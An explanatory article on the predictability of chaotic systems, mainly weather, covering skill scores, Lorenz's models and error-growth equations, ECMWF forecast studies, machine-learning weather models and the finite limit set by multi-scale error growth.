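# Forecasting chaotic systems: point predictions, probabilities and the loss of skill with lead time

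## Chaos, point forecasts and probability forecasts: the basic ideas

We can predict that next July will be warmer than next January in London, but not whether it will rain there on a given afternoon three months from now. At Greenwich, in south-east London, the average daily maximum over 1991–2020 was 8.5 °C in January and 23.8 °C in July, according to the Met Office, the UK's national weather service. Even the average daily minimum in July, 13.9 °C, was higher than the average January maximum. For rain on a particular day, the best forecast available months ahead is a probability. Greenwich gets at least 1 mm of rain on about eight days in an average March, so the chance of that much rain on any given March day is roughly one in four.

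The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in a forecaster's estimate of its current state grow until a detailed forecast is no better than a guess. Its averages and seasonal patterns can remain predictable for much longer. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from weather forecasting, because forecasters issue predictions every day and soon find out whether they were right.

### Determinism without predictability

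The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that describes it completely at one moment. A swinging pendulum's state is two numbers, its angle and its speed. A weather model's state includes temperature, wind and humidity at every point of a grid covering the globe, and Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of weather and climate*, put the total at about ten million numbers. The state at the start of a forecast is the *initial condition*, and the sequence of states that follows is a *trajectory*.

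A law of motion turns one state into the next. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, whose simplified model of a heated fluid launched the modern study of chaos, wrote the general form in *Deterministic nonperiodic flow* (1963) as

dXᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(X₁, …, X_M),  i = 1, …, M

where the X's are the M numbers that make up the state. The rate at which each one changes depends on the present values of them all. Such a law is *deterministic* if a given state always leads to the same later history, a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) calls unique evolution.

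A deterministic system is not necessarily predictable, and the encyclopedia traces much of the confusion about chaos to the assumption that it is. Determinism guarantees that identical states have identical futures. A forecaster also needs nearly identical states to have nearly identical futures, because the measured state only approximates the true one. In a 1903 passage that Weisheimer (2023) quotes, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that even someone who knew the laws of nature perfectly would know the initial situation only approximately, and that a small error there may produce an enormous one later.

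Even a rule with a single variable can be chaotic. One setting of the logistic map, a standard example, replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) at each step. Nothing in it is random, so a run that starts from 0.400 produces the same sequence every time. A second run, started from 0.401, stays close to the first initially. After three steps the two values are 0.520 and 0.512, but after ten they are 0.298 and 0.997. Someone who had measured the starting value as 0.40, correct to two decimal places, could not have known which of these sequences would follow. A third decimal place would have kept the forecast accurate for only a few more steps.

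*Chaos* is deterministic, bounded, non-periodic behaviour in which nearly identical states move apart exponentially fast on average. Mathematicians and scientists have not agreed on a precise definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists counterexamples to every candidate it discusses, but this one is adequate for forecasting. Exponential separation alone does not make a system hard to forecast. Repeatedly multiplying a number by 1.1 also drives neighbouring values apart exponentially, but the values grow without limit and the error stays the same fraction of the total. In a chaotic system the states stay within a limited range, so a growing error eventually becomes as large as that range.

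Real measurements of the atmosphere miss far more than a decimal place. In 1965 Lorenz pointed out that thunderstorms could go undetected between observing stations, and that hurricanes could go unnoticed over parts of the ocean. Satellites now detect those hurricanes, but observations are still incomplete. Palmer names two sources of forecast error besides the starting state. Models are approximate, and outside influences such as volcanic eruptions can alter the weather without warning.

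### Point forecasts, probability forecasts and the base rate

The *lead time* of a forecast is the interval between issuing it and the moment it describes. A *point forecast* gives a single outcome or value with no measure of uncertainty. Palmer tells of a builder who read that the overnight minimum would be 5 °C, laid three thousand square yards of concrete, and lost it all to a frost. Five degrees may well have been the most reasonable single number to give, but the builder needed to know the chance of a temperature below zero, which a point forecast doesn't provide.

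A *probability forecast* gives a probability for each possible outcome, such as 15% for frost and 85% for no frost. For a quantity such as temperature, it gives a probability curve over the possible values. Palmer treats probability forecasts as the fundamental form of weather forecast because the starting data and the models are both uncertain. Forecasters estimate the curve with an ensemble, a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting states or with different versions of a model.

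Every such forecast needs a baseline for comparison. The usual one is *climatology*, the long-run distribution of outcomes (the base rates) for a place and season. Weather services generally compute it over standard 30-year periods, following World Meteorological Organization guidance described in the Met Office's *Climate averages notes*. The one-in-four chance of a wet March day at Greenwich is a climatological forecast. It requires no knowledge of the current state of the atmosphere, so it is as good three months ahead as three days ahead.

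*Skill* is accuracy relative to a reference forecast of this kind. In the Glossary of Meteorology's *Skill* entry, the American Meteorological Society sets the forecaster's typical error, E_f, against the error of the reference method, E_ref. A common way of writing the comparison is

skill score = 1 − E_f / E_ref

If a forecaster's temperature errors average 2 °C and those of climatology average 4 °C, the forecaster's skill score is 0.5. A score of zero means the forecasts were no more accurate than climatology, and a negative score means users would have done better with the climatological averages. The reference may also be *persistence*, the forecast that present conditions will continue. Persistence is hard to beat over a few hours but easy to beat over a week, so a claim of skill means little unless readers know which reference was used.

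### Root-mean-square error and anomaly correlation

Two measures recur in the literature on weather forecasts. *Root-mean-square error* (RMSE) is the typical size of a miss. For N forecasts f and the matching observations o,

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)² ]

The root-mean-square error has the same units as the forecast, such as degrees, metres or millimetres. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one error of 6 °C adds as much to the sum as nine errors of 2 °C.

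*Anomaly correlation* measures how well the forecast pattern matches the observed one. An anomaly is a departure from the climatological average. In central England, for example, the mean daily maximum for July 2025 was 23.3 °C, an anomaly of +2.9 °C in the Met Office record, while January's 6.3 °C was an anomaly of −0.2 °C. Writing f′ and o′ for the forecast and observed anomalies at each point on a map, the simplest version is

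ACC = Σ f′ᵢo′ᵢ / √( Σ f′ᵢ² · Σ o′ᵢ² )

It runs from +1 (the patterns match) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (highs where there should be lows). The subtraction matters because the seasons can make correlations between raw values misleadingly high, as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015) explains in its user guide. Without it, a forecast would get credit just for predicting that July is warm.

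By convention, a forecast is considered useful while its anomaly correlation (ACC) stays above 0.6. ECMWF found empirically that this threshold marks roughly the range up to which forecasts place the largest weather patterns with some success. To relate the threshold to RMSE, let A be the typical size of the observed anomalies, which is also the RMSE of always forecasting the average. If the forecast anomalies are equally large, as they should be in a realistic model, then RMSE = A√(2(1 − ACC)).

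| Anomaly correlation | RMSE as a multiple of climatology's error |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.41 |

The conventional threshold is therefore only a little above 0.5, the correlation at which a model's raw output is no better than climatology, the long-term average. Below 0.5 it is worse. When no correlation is left, the forecast's error levels off at 41% above climatology's, because the forecast still has large anomalies but they are in the wrong places. A forecast with a correlation of 0.4 still has some value, because shrinking its anomalies towards zero would bring its error back below climatology's, although the map would be blander and no longer look like real weather. For this reason, ECMWF regards too little variability as a fault in a model but as desirable in a point forecast prepared for users.

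Averaging an ensemble has a similar smoothing effect, which also affects the scores. ECMWF reports that the anomaly correlation of a single forecast currently falls to 0.6 at around day 8 or 9, typically, and that of the ensemble average at around day 10. The 0.6 threshold is a convention, and a stricter one gives a shorter useful range. NOAA's *GEFS Anomaly Correlation Coefficient (2017–2024)* also tracks the lead time at which the agency's forecasts fall to 0.8.

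The two measures can also disagree. When a stationary high-pressure system blocks the usual westerly winds, anomalies are large, so a forecast can have a good correlation but a poor RMSE. The reverse can happen during ordinary westerly spells.

### Three separate questions

People who ask how far ahead the weather is predictable may be asking any of three things.

Forecasters can predict details, such as the position of a storm or the rain on a particular afternoon, only up to a certain lead time. For weather, the usual estimate is about two weeks, but it depends on how the limit is defined. Warner (2012), in *Predictability*, gives two definitions. Under the first, predictability ends when two model runs from slightly different starting states differ as much as two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere. Under the second, it ends when a forecast resembles the real weather no better than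 persistence or climatology does. In the table above, raw model output measured against climatology reaches the second limit at a correlation of 0.5 and the first at 0, so the second comes sooner.

Some coarse features of a chaotic system can be predicted further ahead than its details. *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, in Science News, quotes Lorenz's 1963 warning that any error in observing the present may rule out a usable forecast of "an instantaneous state" far ahead. That warning does not cover averages, such as the mean over a month. In 1965 Lorenz concluded that if a system varies non-periodically and its state is imperfectly known, forecasts by any method get worse with range until only the periodic component can be predicted. The seasonal cycle is such a component, which is why typical July conditions can be forecast much further ahead than rain on a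 particular day. A limit on forecasting daily detail therefore doesn't by itself determine whether seasonal averages or climate can be predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy even calls it a myth that chaotic systems are unpredictable.

The remaining question is how confident a forecaster should sound. The answers to the other two questions don't settle this, since a forecaster can be too sure or too timid about tomorrow's weather. In 1906 the forecaster Cooke wrote that forecasters know when they feel sure and when they feel doubtful, and that this "forms a very important part of the prediction" (quoted in lecture slides from CUSO, a Swiss university network).

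### Confidence and skill

Confidence is how close the stated probabilities are to 0 or 1, while skill is how much the forecast improves on the base rate. The two are easy to confuse because an expert who is nearly always right seems skilled.

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the classic case in detail. In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, predicted whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert had pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions.

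Finley did have some skill, however, which the percentage correct also obscured. Tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts, against a base rate of under 2%, so 100 tornado forecasts issued at random would have produced about two hits. Gilbert devised a score that subtracts the hits expected by chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Finley's forecasts score 0.216, and always forecasting "no tornado" scores 0.

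The forecast that July will be warmer than January is like the "no tornado" forecasts. So is a forecast of no air frost at Greenwich next 15 July, since the 1991–2020 average for the whole month is 0.00 days. Both are as close to certain as weather forecasts get, because the outcome hardly varies, but neither uses the present state of the atmosphere, and their skill measured against climatology is zero. A forecaster who had predicted in spring 2025 that July in central England would be nearly 3 °C warmer than usual would have shown skill, unless the prediction was a lucky guess.

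A skilful forecast can also be less certain than the base rate. Suppose the climatological chance of rain on a March day is 26%, and five days ahead a forecaster raises it to 50%. No probability is less certain than 50% for a yes-or-no event, but if it rains on about half of the days that get this forecast, the forecaster has identified days when rain is nearly twice as likely as usual.

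## How small errors grow with lead time

How soon a forecast loses skill depends on how fast the error in its starting state grows, and we can't work out that rate just from knowing that a system is chaotic. In 1963, Lorenz used a model small enough to run on a desk-sized computer to show why errors must grow. Useful estimates of the rate came later, from larger models and real forecasts.

### Lorenz's three-variable model

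The model in *Deterministic nonperiodic flow* represents a layer of fluid heated from below. When the heating is strong enough, warm fluid rises, cold fluid sinks, and the layer turns over in rolls. Lorenz cut down a larger set of equations, which Barry Saltzman had derived, to three:

dX/dt = −σX + σY

dY/dt = −XZ + rX − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X is proportional to the strength of the circulation, and its sign gives the direction of turning. Y is proportional to the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z to how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The constants describe the fluid (σ), the shape of the rolls (b) and the strength of the heating (r). Lorenz chose σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28, which is slightly above the value of r at which steady circulation becomes unstable for that σ and b (24.74).

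The products XZ and XY make the equations nonlinear. If they were linear, constant heating would eventually produce a constant response. Lorenz started the model almost at rest and advanced it in small steps. The circulation overshot, came close to a steady state and then oscillated around it with slowly growing swings. After about 1,650 steps it began to reverse direction at irregular intervals, sometimes after one swing and sometimes after three or more, even though the equations contain nothing random and the heating stayed constant.

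The paper also has a general proof for deterministic systems whose states stay within bounds, and in which a small change in the state makes only a small change a short time later. Lorenz proved that if a trajectory of such a system has left all start-up effects behind and never settles into repetition, it is unstable, meaning that some states arbitrarily close to it will eventually move well away from it. A bounded trajectory of this kind must at some point come back very close to a state it has visited before. If it were stable, it would from then on stay close to its own past and so nearly repeat itself, which contradicts the assumption that it never settles into repetition.

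The proof covers non-periodic trajectories in general. Lorenz's only evidence that the three-variable model has them was a numerical solution of limited length. He thought this evidence was strong but wrote that his conclusions "cannot be regarded as mathematically proven".

Lorenz used the theorem to warn that forecasting the atmosphere far ahead requires exact knowledge of its present state, and he supported the warning with an argument that doesn't depend on determinism. If two past weather situations were so alike that their differences could be errors of observation, the weather that followed them must still have differed eventually, because the weather has never been seen to repeat in a cycle. No method working from those observations could have been right both times. If no such pair has yet occurred, the argument doesn't rule out an accurate very-long-range method.

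Lorenz wrote that, as far as the theorem shows, "very-long-range" could mean "a few days or a few centuries". To estimate the timescale for a given model, he suggested running it from pairs of nearly identical states and measuring how long they take to separate.

### The Lyapunov exponent and the forecast horizon

The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If two trajectories start a distance e₀ apart and are e(t) apart after a time t, the largest exponent of the system is

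λ = lim(t→∞) lim(e₀→0) (1/t) ln[ e(t)/e₀ ]

The inner limit keeps the gap so small that it never runs into the bounds of the system. The outer one averages the growth over all the states that the trajectory visits. A positive λ means exponential separation on average, so while an error is small

e(t) ≈ e₀ e^(λt)

Suppose a user can tolerate an error of size Δ. Setting e(T) = Δ and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

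T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/e₀)

Errors that grow exponentially at rate λ double in a time (ln 2)/λ. Halving the initial error e₀ therefore extends the forecast horizon T by exactly one doubling time, however accurate the measurements already were. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error adds two days, and halving it again adds two more. Reducing the initial error a thousandfold adds only about ten doubling times, which is 20 days in this example.

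The logistic map of the previous section has λ = ln 2 per step, so small errors double at each step on average. With an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives a horizon of 6.6 steps. The two runs from 0.400 and 0.401 first differ by more than 0.1 at the eighth step, so the formula is roughly right for this pair.

The exponential model of error growth has two weaknesses as a guide to the weather. It assumes that the growth rate λ stays the same however small the error becomes, but errors grow much faster in small-scale weather features than in large ones. It also puts no limit on how large errors can grow.

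### Saturation and the quadratic equation

An error reaches *saturation*, and stops growing, once the forecast has as little in common with reality as a map drawn at random from the same season of past years. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, described the whole course of growth with one equation:

dE/dt = aE − bE²

E is the root-mean-square difference between two maps. While E is small, the squared term hardly matters and the error grows exponentially at the rate a. As E increases, the squared term cancels more of the growth, until the two terms balance at E∞ = a/b. Growth in metres per day is fastest at half of that value. If x = E/E∞ is the error as a fraction of saturation, the solution is

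x/(1 − x) = e^(a(t − t₀))

where t₀ is the time at which the error reaches one half of saturation.

The ratio on the left doubles every (ln 2)/a days, even when the error has nearly stopped growing. The doubling time of very small errors therefore equals the time an error takes to grow from one third of saturation to one half, or from one half to two thirds, so a researcher can infer it from large errors. Lorenz assumed the squared term rather than deriving it from the physics of the atmosphere. He needed a negative term to stop the growth, and a square was the simplest choice that had given reasonable results in his earlier work.

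### A hundred days of ECMWF forecasts

Lorenz used ECMWF's maps of the 500-millibar height, the altitude at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, roughly half its value at sea level. He had eleven maps for each of the 100 days from 1 December 1980 to 10 March 1981. One was the *analysis*, the centre's estimate of the actual state, and the other ten were forecasts for that day made one to ten days earlier.

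He needed no new model runs. Monday's forecast for Tuesday and Tuesday's analysis are two slightly different estimates of Tuesday's weather. The model had already carried both forward to Wednesday, the first as Monday's two-day forecast and the second as Tuesday's one-day forecast. Comparing those two forecasts shows how much the original difference grew in the model in a day, and longer forecasts extend the comparison to nine days.

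The smallest average difference, between analyses and one-day forecasts, was 25 m, and it doubled in about 3.5 days. Larger differences grew by smaller proportions and approached about 110 m. The growth rate depended almost entirely on the size of the difference. Lorenz fitted the quadratic equation to the daily increases and obtained a saturation level of 109.9 m and a doubling time of 2.40 days for small errors.

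The two doubling times are compatible because a 25 m difference is already 23% of saturation, so the squared term is slowing its growth. The fitted curve takes about 3.6 days to go from 25 m to 50 m. But the 2.4-day doubling time is extrapolated to errors smaller than any in the data.

With a = (ln 2)/2.4 per day, an error takes (1/a) ln[(1 − x₀)/x₀] days to grow from a fraction x₀ of saturation to one half. An initial error of 5% of saturation takes 3.46 × ln 19 = 10.2 days, compared with 8.0 days if growth stayed exponential. The last column below gives the time to reach 71% of saturation, where a realistic forecast has the same error as climatology and a skill score of zero.

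| Initial error, % of saturation | Days to reach 50% | Days to reach 71% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 13.2 |
| 2.5 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| 1.25 | 15.1 | 18.2 |

Each halving of the starting error adds about two and a half days, and the gain shrinks towards 2.4 days as the errors get smaller. These figures assume a perfect model whose errors follow the equation at every size, but real forecasts deteriorate faster at first. Buizza (2010), in *Horizontal resolution impact on short- and long-range forecast error*, put the error of ECMWF's starting maps over the Northern Hemisphere in winter 2007–08 at about 5 m, close to the 5% row. The error was 10.6 m after one day and 20.1 m after two, so it roughly doubled each day.

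### Lorenz's lower and upper bounds

Existing forecasts set a lower bound on predictability, since the skill they have is clearly attainable. Lorenz estimated the upper bound by comparing the model's forecasts with one another. Even if the true laws of the atmosphere replaced the model after the first day, the one-day error would still grow at the rate at which similar atmospheric states naturally diverge, and no forecast starting from that error could do better. ECMWF's actual forecast errors grew faster than this, and the difference measured how much a better model could improve the forecasts.

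Lorenz then brought the two bounds closer together. He adjusted each component of the forecast maps so that its average and variability matched those of the analyses, which reduced the estimated doubling time to 2.16 days. Restricting the comparison to the Northern Hemisphere, where observations were more plentiful, reduced it to 1.85 days. He attributed the second reduction to winter, when northern weather systems are most active.

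From these corrected forecasts, he estimated that a better model could make ten-day forecasts as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, and 13.5-day forecasts as good as the ten-day ones, even if one-day forecasts did not improve. Halving the one-day error would extend the range by about two more days. He thought it was possible to forecast daily weather patterns better than by guesswork nearly two weeks ahead, but doing so a month or more ahead still appeared impossible.

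The upper bound is only as reliable as the one-day error and growth rate used to calculate it. Lorenz could not set a limit on how accurate one-day forecasts might become, although he expected unobserved small-scale weather to impose one. In his pessimistic reading, more realistic models would keep shortening the estimated doubling time until the upper bound fell to the lower one. He also warned that his data covered only one variable and one winter, and that other curves would fit the points about as well as his parabola.

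### Why estimates of the doubling time differ

The pessimistic reading was partly right. The table combines the estimates that Lorenz and Buizza list.

| Model or forecasts | Doubling time of small errors |
|---|---|
| Lorenz's 28-variable model, 1965 | about 4 days |
| Early global models, 1966 | 5 days |
| Smagorinsky's nine-level model, 1969 | 3 days |
| ECMWF, winter 1980–81, whole globe | 2.4 days |
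| ECMWF, winter 1980–81, Northern Hemisphere, corrected | 1.85 days |
| ECMWF, winter 2000–01, first two forecast days | 1.1–1.4 days |

Buizza links the last reduction to finer resolution and more realistic physics, which gave the model more lifelike activity at all scales. The earlier, smoother models had made the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Forecasts still improved over the period, even though errors grew faster in the newer models, so the improvement must have come from smaller initial errors and smaller errors in the models themselves.

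Published figures for error growth disagree partly because many researchers fit squared error. As Peña (2026) points out in *When is logistic error growth a spectral reduction?*, squared error grows at twice the rate of the error itself. Bach, Crisan and Ghil (2024), in *Forecast error growth*, compared every pair of forecasts in ECMWF's 50-member ensemble for each day of January 2007, producing 37,975 growth curves. They fitted a growth rate of 0.61 per day to the squared difference, which therefore doubles in 1.1 days. The difference in metres doubles in 2.3 days, close to Lorenz's global figure.

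Even specialists can confuse the growth rate of an error with that of its square. Dalcher and Kalnay reanalysed Lorenz's data in 1987 and found a growth rate of 0.43 per day. Buizza converts this to a doubling time of about 1.7 days and calls it shorter than Lorenz's 1.85 days. But in the equation as Bach and colleagues write it, the rate applies to the squared error. If so, the comparable doubling time is 3.2 days, which is longer than Lorenz's.

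Dalcher and Kalnay's equation also has an extra term. With v for the squared error and v∞ for its saturation level, it reads

dv/dt = (αv + s)(1 − v/v∞)

The constant s, originally meant to represent faults in the model, adds error at a steady rate however much is already there, so it matters most when v is small. With the values that Bach and colleagues obtained, a difference of 15 m grows at a rate that would double it in about 1.3 days, and one of 50 m at a rate that would take about 3 days. A doubling time therefore means little without the size of error it applies to, and differences in that size explain most of the apparent conflict between 1.1–1.4 days and 2.3 days. Dalcher and Kalnay preferred to state when the error reaches given fractions of saturation. For the Northern Hemisphere winter that Lorenz studied, they found that it took 5.5 days to reach 50% and 12 days to reach 95%.

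It is unclear what s represents. Bach and colleagues note that earlier studies needed a positive value of s even when they compared a model with itself, where faults in the model cancel out. Peña constructed two examples, each with two scales of motion. In one, errors grow in step at both scales, and in the other they grow sooner at one scale than at the other. The total error follows exactly the same S-shaped curve in both examples. A curve like Lorenz's can therefore summarise how fast forecasts deteriorate without showing where in the atmosphere the errors are growing, or why.

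### Why some days are more predictable than others

All these rates are averages over many starting states. In the logistic map, a small error at x gets multiplied by 4 − 8x at the next step, ignoring its sign. Near x = 0 or x = 1 the error almost quadruples, and near x = 0.5 it nearly vanishes. The gap between the runs from 0.400 and 0.401 shows both effects:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
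|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.220 |

After four steps the runs are about as close as when they started, because both had just passed near 0.5. Four steps later the gap is more than 200 times as wide. A forecast issued at step 0 with this initial error stays usable for seven steps, but one issued at step 4 with an error of the same size stays usable for only three.

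*Deterministic nonperiodic flow* contains the same calculation for the convection model. Lorenz plotted each peak of Z against the next, and the points fell on a single curve. A small error in one peak is multiplied by the slope of the curve there, so the growth over several peaks is the product of the slopes. The slope seemed to be steeper than 1 everywhere, which is why every trajectory looked unstable, but it was steeper in some places than in others. In his 28-variable model of the atmosphere, too, the growth rate was "highly dependent" on the weather situation, and the four-day doubling time was a long-term average.

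Operational forecasts vary in the same way. Bach and colleagues recorded when each of their forecast pairs crossed a given level of difference. The times varied, with a longer tail on the late side because a minority of pairs stayed close for unusually long. To reproduce this spread, they added random fluctuations in the growth rate to Dalcher and Kalnay's equation. If s and saturation are ignored, fluctuations of the fitted strength typically make the difference within a pair about 25% larger or smaller than average after five days, for pairs that start equally far apart. This is equivalent to shifting the lead time by about three-quarters of a day in either direction.

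Those differences are global averages, in which good and bad regions partly cancel, so the forecast for a single region can be much worse. *Links between Predictability Barriers and Diabatic Processes* describes "forecast busts", in which the anomaly correlation over the North Atlantic falls to near zero as early as day five, when an ordinary forecast is still well above the 0.6 threshold. Rodwell and colleagues found in 2013 that the worst six-day busts over central Europe had a common precursor, a trough of low pressure over the Rockies with warm, moist air spreading north across the eastern United States. Large thunderstorm systems were active there, and the researchers suspected that errors in simulating them contributed to the busts.

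A forecaster who sees that pattern has reason to be less confident than usual about Europe in the following week. More generally, forecasters can estimate how predictable a particular day is from how quickly the members of an ensemble separate.

### Current ECMWF and machine-learning forecasts

*Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)* (Magnusson, 2026) applies the 1982 method to recent ECMWF forecasts and uses the error-growth equation to discuss machine-learning models, which learn to predict the weather from past data. Magnusson concludes that forecasts have improved substantially since 1982 but that considerable errors remain in variables near the ground. Lorenz's figures were for a smooth field high above the surface, so they are a poor guide to tomorrow's temperature in a particular valley.

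ECMWF began issuing machine-learning forecasts operationally in 2025. According to its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, their errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of its physics-based model for most variables, at ranges out to 15 days. In Lorenz's equation, if small errors double every 2.4 days, lowering an error at half its saturation value by 5 to 15% adds between a third of a day and one day of lead time. For precipitation, ECMWF reports a gain of up to one day.

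Part of that gain may come from smoother maps, since smoothing by itself lowers the root-mean-square error. Training a model to minimise squared error encourages smoothing. Most of the machine-learning models that Selz and Craig examined in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) produced much smoother forecasts than a physics-based model with a similar grid.

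Selz and Craig's experiments are also relevant to whether Lorenz's upper bound can be trusted when it is calculated from a machine-learning model, because the bound depends on how fast the model's own forecasts separate. They ran six such models and a physics-based model, ICON, from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the normal uncertainty. In the most detailed version of ICON, the variance of the wind between runs increased about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. By about 48 hours it was doubling roughly once a day, so the wind differences themselves were doubling about every two days.

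From then on the machine-learning models had similar growth rates, but none of them reproduced the early burst in a physically consistent way. Some showed no burst, and in the rest numerical noise caused it. The 1982 method should therefore give a reasonable growth rate for errors of today's size when applied to these models, but it would overestimate how much lead time forecasters could gain by making the initial errors far smaller.

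## Why small-scale detail becomes unpredictable first

In the atmosphere, how fast a forecast error grows depends on the size of the weather feature, so halving the initial error does not always extend the forecast by the same amount of time. In a 1972 talk on whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, Lorenz said that errors in the coarse structure of the weather, which ordinary observing networks can resolve, doubled in about three days, while errors in fine structure, such as the positions of individual clouds, doubled in hours or less.

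Lorenz argued that errors in the fine structure, once they are large enough, cause errors in the coarse structure. Fast error growth among the clouds therefore matters, even though nobody tries to forecast individual clouds a week ahead. The resulting coarse errors are appreciable after a day or so, and they then grow as if they had been there from the start. As a result, halving the fine-scale observation error, which he called a formidable task, would extend forecasts of the coarse structure by only hours or less. He considered the spread of errors to larger scales less firmly established than the two growth rates.

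### Why a single Lyapunov exponent misleads

The Lyapunov exponent is the growth rate of errors so small that they never reach any limit. In a system with many scales, the smallest and quickest eddies determine the exponent because such errors grow fastest there. Suppose that errors in cloud positions double every hour. They stop growing once the clouds are in entirely the wrong places, and clouds account for only a small part of the wind's energy. After that, the total error grows only as fast as errors in larger features do. Tomorrow's weather map can therefore still be useful, even though an error that kept doubling every hour would grow 17-million-fold in a day. In the same way, turbulence can have a large exponent and still be predictable for a long time at large scales, as the review *Predictability: a way to characterize Complexity* points out.

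Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, built a model that shows the handover from one scale to the next. They linked five copies of a simple chaotic system, each with swings ten times as large as those of the copy below it and half as fast. A small error grew at the rate of the fastest copy until it saturated there, then at the rate of the next, and so on. Overall, the growth rate halved each time the error became ten times larger. For an error of size E, this kind of growth follows

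dE/dt = aE^(1−β)

where β is positive, so that the proportional growth rate, aE^(−β), increases without limit as the error shrinks. The time for an initial error E₀ to reach a tolerance Δ is then

T = (Δ^β − E₀^β) / (aβ)

As E₀ approaches zero, T approaches the finite value Δ^β/(aβ). Brisch and Kantz fitted the equation to published error growth in a US global forecast model and obtained β = 0.63 and a = 0.1 per day, with saturation set to 1. The table compares the resulting forecast horizons with those for exponential growth that doubles the error every 2.4 days. Both columns ignore the slowdown in error growth near saturation.

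| Initial error, % of saturation | Power-law growth | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.2 days | 8.0 days |
| 1 | 15.0 days | 15.9 days |
| 0.1 | 15.7 days | 23.9 days |
| approaching 0 | 15.9 days | no limit |

Under the power law, reducing the error from 10% to 1% adds nearly three days, but the next tenfold reduction adds only 16 hours. The last row is an extrapolation. A model with a finite grid has a smallest eddy and therefore a fastest growth rate, so the power law can't hold down to zero error in the model.

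### Lorenz's 1969 model

In 1969, Lorenz proposed a finite limit to prediction in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*. He suggested that no observer could distinguish some deterministic fluids from indeterministic ones. In such a fluid, two states that differ by a small observational error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time. This time is an *intrinsic limit* on forecast skill because reducing the initial error, short of eliminating it, doesn't extend it.

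Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, calls this "the real butterfly effect" to distinguish it from the sensitivity to initial conditions in Lorenz's three-variable model of 1963. In that model, reducing the initial error always extends how far ahead one can forecast, so any date can be forecast if the starting state is accurate enough. The model has no hierarchy of scales through which an error could spread from small to large.

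Lorenz's 1969 model has 21 wavelength bands, each at half the wavelength of the one above, from 40,000 km (the Earth's circumference) down to 38 m. Lorenz started from an equation for two-dimensional flow and derived how the average energy of the error in each band responds to errors in all the others. Once the error in a band saturated, he held it constant but let it keep affecting the other bands. In his best-known experiment, he confined the initial error to very small scales. The table shows when a selection of the scales became unpredictable.

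| Scale of motion | Range of predictability |
|---|---|
| 38 m | 2.9 minutes |
| Cumulus clouds | about 1 hour |
| 625 km | 15.7 hours |
| 1,250 km | 1.1 days |
| Synoptic scale (travelling highs and lows) | a few days |
| 40,000 km | 16.8 days |

The error takes less than a day to spread from a scale of 38 m to one of 625 km. The last few doublings of scale take up most of the 16.8 days.

### Deriving the finite limit

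An *energy spectrum* describes how the wind's kinetic energy is divided among scales. The wavenumber k is inversely proportional to the size ℓ of an eddy, and E(k) is the energy per unit of wavenumber. Over a wide range of scales, E(k) is often proportional to k^(−p), where −p is the slope of the spectrum on a logarithmic graph. *Atmospheric Predictability* (Durran and Gingrich, 2014) uses aircraft measurements in which the slope is −5/3 at wavelengths below about 400 km and gradually steepens to −3 at longer ones.

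The *turnover time* τ of an eddy is the time its own motion takes to carry air a distance equal to its size. The typical speed of an eddy is v = √(kE(k)), so apart from constant factors

τ = ℓ/v ∝ [k³E(k)]^(−1/2) ∝ ℓ^((3−p)/2)

With p = 5/3, the turnover time is proportional to ℓ^(2/3). An eddy half as large takes 0.63 times as long to turn over, and one an eighth as large takes a quarter as long.

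Now assume, as the meteorologist D. K. Lilly did in the early 1970s, that error in eddies of one size takes about one turnover time to ruin the forecast of eddies twice as large. If the error starts at infinitesimally small scales and the largest eddies have turnover time τ_L, the total time to reach them is

T = τ_L (1 + 2^(−2/3) + 2^(−4/3) + …) = τ_L / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7 τ_L

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum. Its first three terms make up three quarters of the total, so a forecaster with perfect knowledge of everything larger than an eighth of the largest scale would have three quarters of the attainable range. Perfect knowledge down to one sixty-fourth of the largest scale would give 94%. In *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, Shen, Pielke and Zeng (2024) calculate that extending Lorenz's model to all scales below 38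 m would add about a minute and a half to the range at the largest scale.

With a steeper spectrum, small eddies have less energy and turn over more slowly, so the series shrinks more slowly too.

| Slope of spectrum | Time for each step, relative to the next larger step | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| −5/3 | 0.63 | 2.7 τ_L |
| −7/3 | 0.79 | 4.8 τ_L |
| −3 | 1 | no limit |

At a slope of −3, every step takes the same amount of time, so the sum diverges. Each halving of the smallest scale that forecasters can observe then adds another full turnover time. Lorenz found the first two ratios in his model's output and extrapolated the third.

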